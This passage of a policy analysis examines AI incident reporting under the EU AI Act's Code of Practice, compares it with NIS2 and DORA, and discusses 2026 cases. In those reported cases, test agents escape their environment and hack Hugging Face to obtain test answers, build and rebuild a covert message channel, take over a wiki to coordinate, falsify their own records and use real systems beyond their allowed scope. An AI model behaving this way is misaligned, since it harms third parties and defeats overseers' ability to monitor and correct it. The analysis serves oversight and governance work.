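The Code combines severity-based deadlines for the first report with the later reporting stages of the cyber laws, but it has no 24-hour early warning. This gap matters most for cybersecurity breaches. If an AI model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to warn its CSIRT within 24 hours, perhaps without knowing that an AI model was responsible. The laboratory might know this and have up to five days to report it, although if it had the facts on the first day, it would find it hard to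 argue that a four-day wait was not undue delay. But neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to answer a report or alert CSIRTs, so a faster report would not necessarily help the hospital.

It is also uncertain whether such an attack is a serious incident if it causes none of the harms in Article 3(49). The Code's five-day limit covers a breach that the model's involvement led to, wherever it occurs. The Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which might mean only attacks on the provider. The Code cannot settle this, because its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions.

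### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under Commitment 9, near misses appear only in the ninth item, as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. If a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the provider has no incident to report.

The provider still has to take near misses into account when it identifies the risks of its models. A near miss that suggests these risks are no longer acceptable is also a ground for reassessing its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages them. If the provider updates the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office could therefore learn of a near miss from the revised framework, but it would not necessarily receive an account of the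 event. Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office also expects "proactive reporting" from these providers, but the guidelines do not specify what they should report. NIS2 is clearer because it expressly allows voluntary reports of near misses.

### The template and the fear of self-incrimination

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields match the information required by Commitment 9. The law firm act legal argued in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that a template for staged reporting should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Providers file reports through EU SEND, a secure platform. They must also use it for their safety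 frameworks, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code has a recital to the same effect. This should make it easier to report doubtful cases, though act legal points out that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital is also weaker than the equivalent clause in NIS2, which is part of a directive and expressly mentions liability. A recital in a voluntary code does not prevent the AI Office from using a report as evidence that the provider neglected its safeguards, or an injured person from seeking the report for a lawsuit. The initial report must cover the chain of events and the model's role, so it may contain much of what a claimant would need.

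### Who has signed, and what binds the others

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 do not make models in the most capable class, so that chapter does not currently apply to them. Meta refused to sign because it believed the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either.

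Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. A non-signatory has to show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. But the Code's deadlines do not bind it, so if it reported a theft of model weights after nine days, the Commission would have to show that this was an undue delay.

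For a signatory, missing the five-day limit is not in itself a breach of the Act, but it would be strong evidence of undue delay. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, under a policy in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. It may reduce the fine for a provider that adheres to the Code. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail.

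### The four regimes compared

The Article 55 column gives the Code's deadlines, which apply to signatories. For other providers, the only time limit is "without undue delay".

| | NIS2 | DORA | Article 73 | Article 55 with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant incident, including one that could cause serious harm | Major ICT-related incident | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Serious incident involving a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
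| Start of clock | Awareness of the significant incident | Classification as major, with an outer limit from awareness of the incident | Awareness of the serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved |
| First report | 24 hours | 4 hours from classification, and no later than 24 hours from awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
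| Interim report | 72 hours from awareness; further updates on request | 72 hours from the first report, then updates | None required | At least every four weeks while unresolved |
| Final report | One month from the 72-hour notification, or from the end of handling if the incident is still ongoing then | One month from the intermediate report or its latest update | No date set for completing an incomplete report | 60 days from resolution |
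| Recipient | CSIRT or other competent authority | Financial supervisor | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Recipient's duty to respond | Initial feedback, where possible within 24 hours, and advice on request | Acknowledgement of receipt; feedback is optional | Appropriate measures within seven days | None specified |

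## The first tests: incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 two American AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had also taken over an abandoned website. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, so the cases show how its reporting rules work in practice.

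### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without any human instruction.

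Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, apparently as a possible victim itself. On 19 July OpenAI found an attack on its own internal systems and traced it to the models it was testing. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both attacks were part of the same incident. It told the public on 21 July.

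OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI notified the AI Office, but the date of that notice does not appear to be public.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises an August talk by two OpenAI employees. Agents in supposedly separate tests had been passing messages to each other for about two months before an unrelated outage exposed the channel. OpenAI closed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed cooperation eventually led to the break-in. The discovery of the first channel was a near miss, and neither Article 55 nor the Code required OpenAI to report it separately.

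### The deadlines applied

The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches could run from 19 July, when OpenAI knew that its models had attacked its own systems, or from 20 July, when it knew about the attack on Hugging Face. The NIS2 columns in the table are hypothetical, because NIS2 requires the organisation whose systems are hit to report and would not oblige a laboratory to report its model's attack on another organisation.

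| Awareness begins | NIS2 early warning (24 hours) | NIS2 notification (72 hours) | Code, initial report (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | 20 July | 22 July | 24 July |
| 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July |

If OpenAI told the AI Office on the day it told the public, it met the Code's limit on either reading. OpenAI would have met the 24-hour limit only if the period began on 20 July and it filed early enough in the day.

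Most of the delay came before any of these periods began. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the compromise to connect it with its own models, or 11 on Hugging Face's dates. A deadline that runs from awareness would not have shortened that time, but a report from the victim might have. If Hugging Face had been subject to NIS2 and had recognised the attack by 13 July, its early warning would have been due on 14 July, six days before OpenAI made the connection. A CSIRT could then have alerted other firms. An alert might not have made OpenAI look harder at its own tests, since it took four days to make the link even after the public announcement.

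OpenAI took longer to publish a fuller account. In late July, Arnold and Llerena listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, such as how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether similar incidents had preceded it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, together with reports by two independent research firms. If OpenAI had filed an NIS2 notification on 23 July, its final report would have been due on 23 August, three days before the technical report came out. One month therefore seems a realistic period for investigating such an incident, at least for a company under heavy pressure to explain itself.

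### Three organisations and a wiki

Anthropic looked for incidents of its own, and on 30 July it published an account of three cases in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. (The Associated Press dates the announcement to 31 July.) According to *The Courtesy Regime*, by the commentator harmoniousdiscourse, Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. If so, it became aware of the incidents between 21 and 30 July, and the Code's five days ended between 26 July and 4 August. The exact date does not seem to be public, nor does whether or when Anthropic told the Commission, or whether it filed a formal incident report.

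Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google had waited nearly two months and spoke only when a newspaper asked for comment.

The wiki case began in the spring, when OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months, they made roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters established that the company's leadership had known for weeks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* recounts. The Commission has confirmed that it received a report but has refused to say when.

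That date matters because "without undue delay" can only be measured from it. If the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the leadership knew by 22 August, two weeks before the confirmation, the Code's limit expired on 27 August. But the takeover may not have counted, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, and OpenAI has not said which obligation it was reporting under.

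The laboratories' own monitoring did not flag any of these three incidents in time. They were identified instead through Hugging Face, a search of old records and a group of outside researchers.

### Does the duty cover models under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, argues that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face case outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters sees the gap as structural, because laboratories run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

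The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing done to gather data outside a laboratory, which suggests a deliberate trial rather than an accident. A court might still decide that a test is no longer internal once the agents are inside another company's servers.

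In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about Hugging Face. They concede that the Act's definition of a serious incident gives them little support, because the only listed harm that plausibly applies is "serious harm to property", and property there seems to mean physical objects. They therefore rely on the Commission's guidelines and the Code, which add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. Neither is binding, but only the Commission enforces these rules. EU courts also interpret a provision in light of its purpose, and the purpose here is to keep the regulator informed of systemic risks.

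Bastians and Herbosch argue that breaches carried out by a model count, as well as breaches of a model. They point out that the model is the actor in self-exfiltration, which is one of the guidelines' examples, and that the Code lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that providers must address.

That leaves Article 2(8), where the argument depends on a fact that Küsters does not discuss, namely that two models took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, were also involved. The incident was already under way by then, although the break-in at Hugging Face came later, according to Bastians and Herbosch. Since the Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", Sol's involvement is enough to trigger the duty to report. The report would also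 have to describe the internal model, because it would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires if it left out the model that carried out most of the attack.

This argument is stronger on scope than on seriousness. By either company's dates, the break-in began no earlier than the day Sol was released, so it is hard to describe the testing of Sol at that point as pre-market testing. But Bastians and Herbosch judge the breach serious mainly because of how the agents behaved. About 1,200 were involved, about 700 joined the attack, and some falsified their own records. These facts show that the model is dangerous but reveal little about how badly Hugging Face was harmed, which is what "serious breach" would ordinarily refer to.

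The two sides are closer on future cases. Bastians and Herbosch accept that an incident involving only internal models might go unreported, and Küsters's reading is more natural in that case. They suggest extending the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, but doubt whether the present Act supports this.

OpenAI has reported incidents inconsistently. It reported the wiki incident, although nobody has shown that it caused harm. In May 2026 its agents also flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident but had received no formal report of it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

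### Would "capable of causing" have caught the wiki?

The Hugging Face incident would probably pass the "capable of causing" test in NIS2, because many developers depend on the models and data it hosts. The wiki incident probably would not, because the site was dormant and it is hard to name a severe disruption the posts could have caused. It was still an incident in the NIS2 sense, since thousands of unauthorised posts compromise the integrity of a website's data.

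The takeover was worrying because it showed that the agents had found a way to coordinate that nobody intended, and similar coordination preceded the attack on Hugging Face. A test based on what the agents' behaviour could lead to, rather than what this event could have led to, might have covered the wiki takeover. It would also have required OpenAI to make a difficult prediction. In the spring, before the Hugging Face attack, the company could have argued in good faith that a lot of odd messages on a dead website threatened no one.

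Other cases raise the same difficulty. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them.

In its proposals for California's AI law, the legal research institute LawAI would make certain observable events reportable whether or not harm results, including an autonomous cyberattack by a model and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. If the wiki agents got around OpenAI's controls, this rule would have made the incident reportable without anyone having to estimate what might have happened next.

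### What the AI Office did

On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office announced 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help because the laboratories' monitoring rarely detected incidents.

In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By mid-October it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

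*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. A complete incident report would largely have covered these points, yet the Commission was still asking about them four months after the Hugging Face incident.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on that basis might never settle whether the companies had a duty to report, though it would still have to address the research exemption.

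OpenAI has since published the disclosure framework it promised in September. Bastians and Herbosch describe it as a sign that the company is willing to share information voluntarily, but warn that a provider can change its mind for competitive reasons. OpenAI has also called for common global reporting standards.

### Faster notices and wider triggers

Another OpenAI case supports the early first notice in staged reporting, which is meant to prevent long waits. After discovering that an agent had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

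Short reporting deadlines are of little use, however, if the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require one within 72 hours. All three states use essentially the same definition, and according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it.

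Arnold and Llerena would require reports on more kinds of events but allow more time for them. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face incident, can be reported less urgently than an emergency that needs the police. Where a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, they would require a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards. This is close to the NIS2 sequence, but without its fixed deadlines.

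Several proposals would add near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the serious ones and trials of "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage candid early reports. Bastians and Herbosch would limit the duty to near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. This is narrower, but it reintroduces the judgement that LawAI wants to avoid.

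Wider reporting duties could discourage the openness they are meant to secure. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could make companies less willing to report voluntarily. Such rules could also discourage efforts like Anthropic's search of its own records, since a company that expects a penalty for each old incident it finds has a reason not to look.

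The other common objection is that the AI Office would receive more reports than it could handle. That depends on what counts as a near miss. If 15 providers each reported one event a week, the office would receive 780 reports a year, less than a quarter of the number of major incidents that financial firms reported under DORA in 2025. That is a lot for 38 new staff with other duties, but probably manageable if most reports are short. The total would be far higher if every attempt by a model to cheat on a test counted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a large laboratory runs millions of such sessions.

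A provider could report individually each time a model gets out of its test environment or gets around a control meant to contain it. For lesser misbehaviour, the periodic, aggregated reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest seem more suitable. Under this rule, the first message channel at OpenAI would have been individually reportable, before the agents reached Hugging Face.
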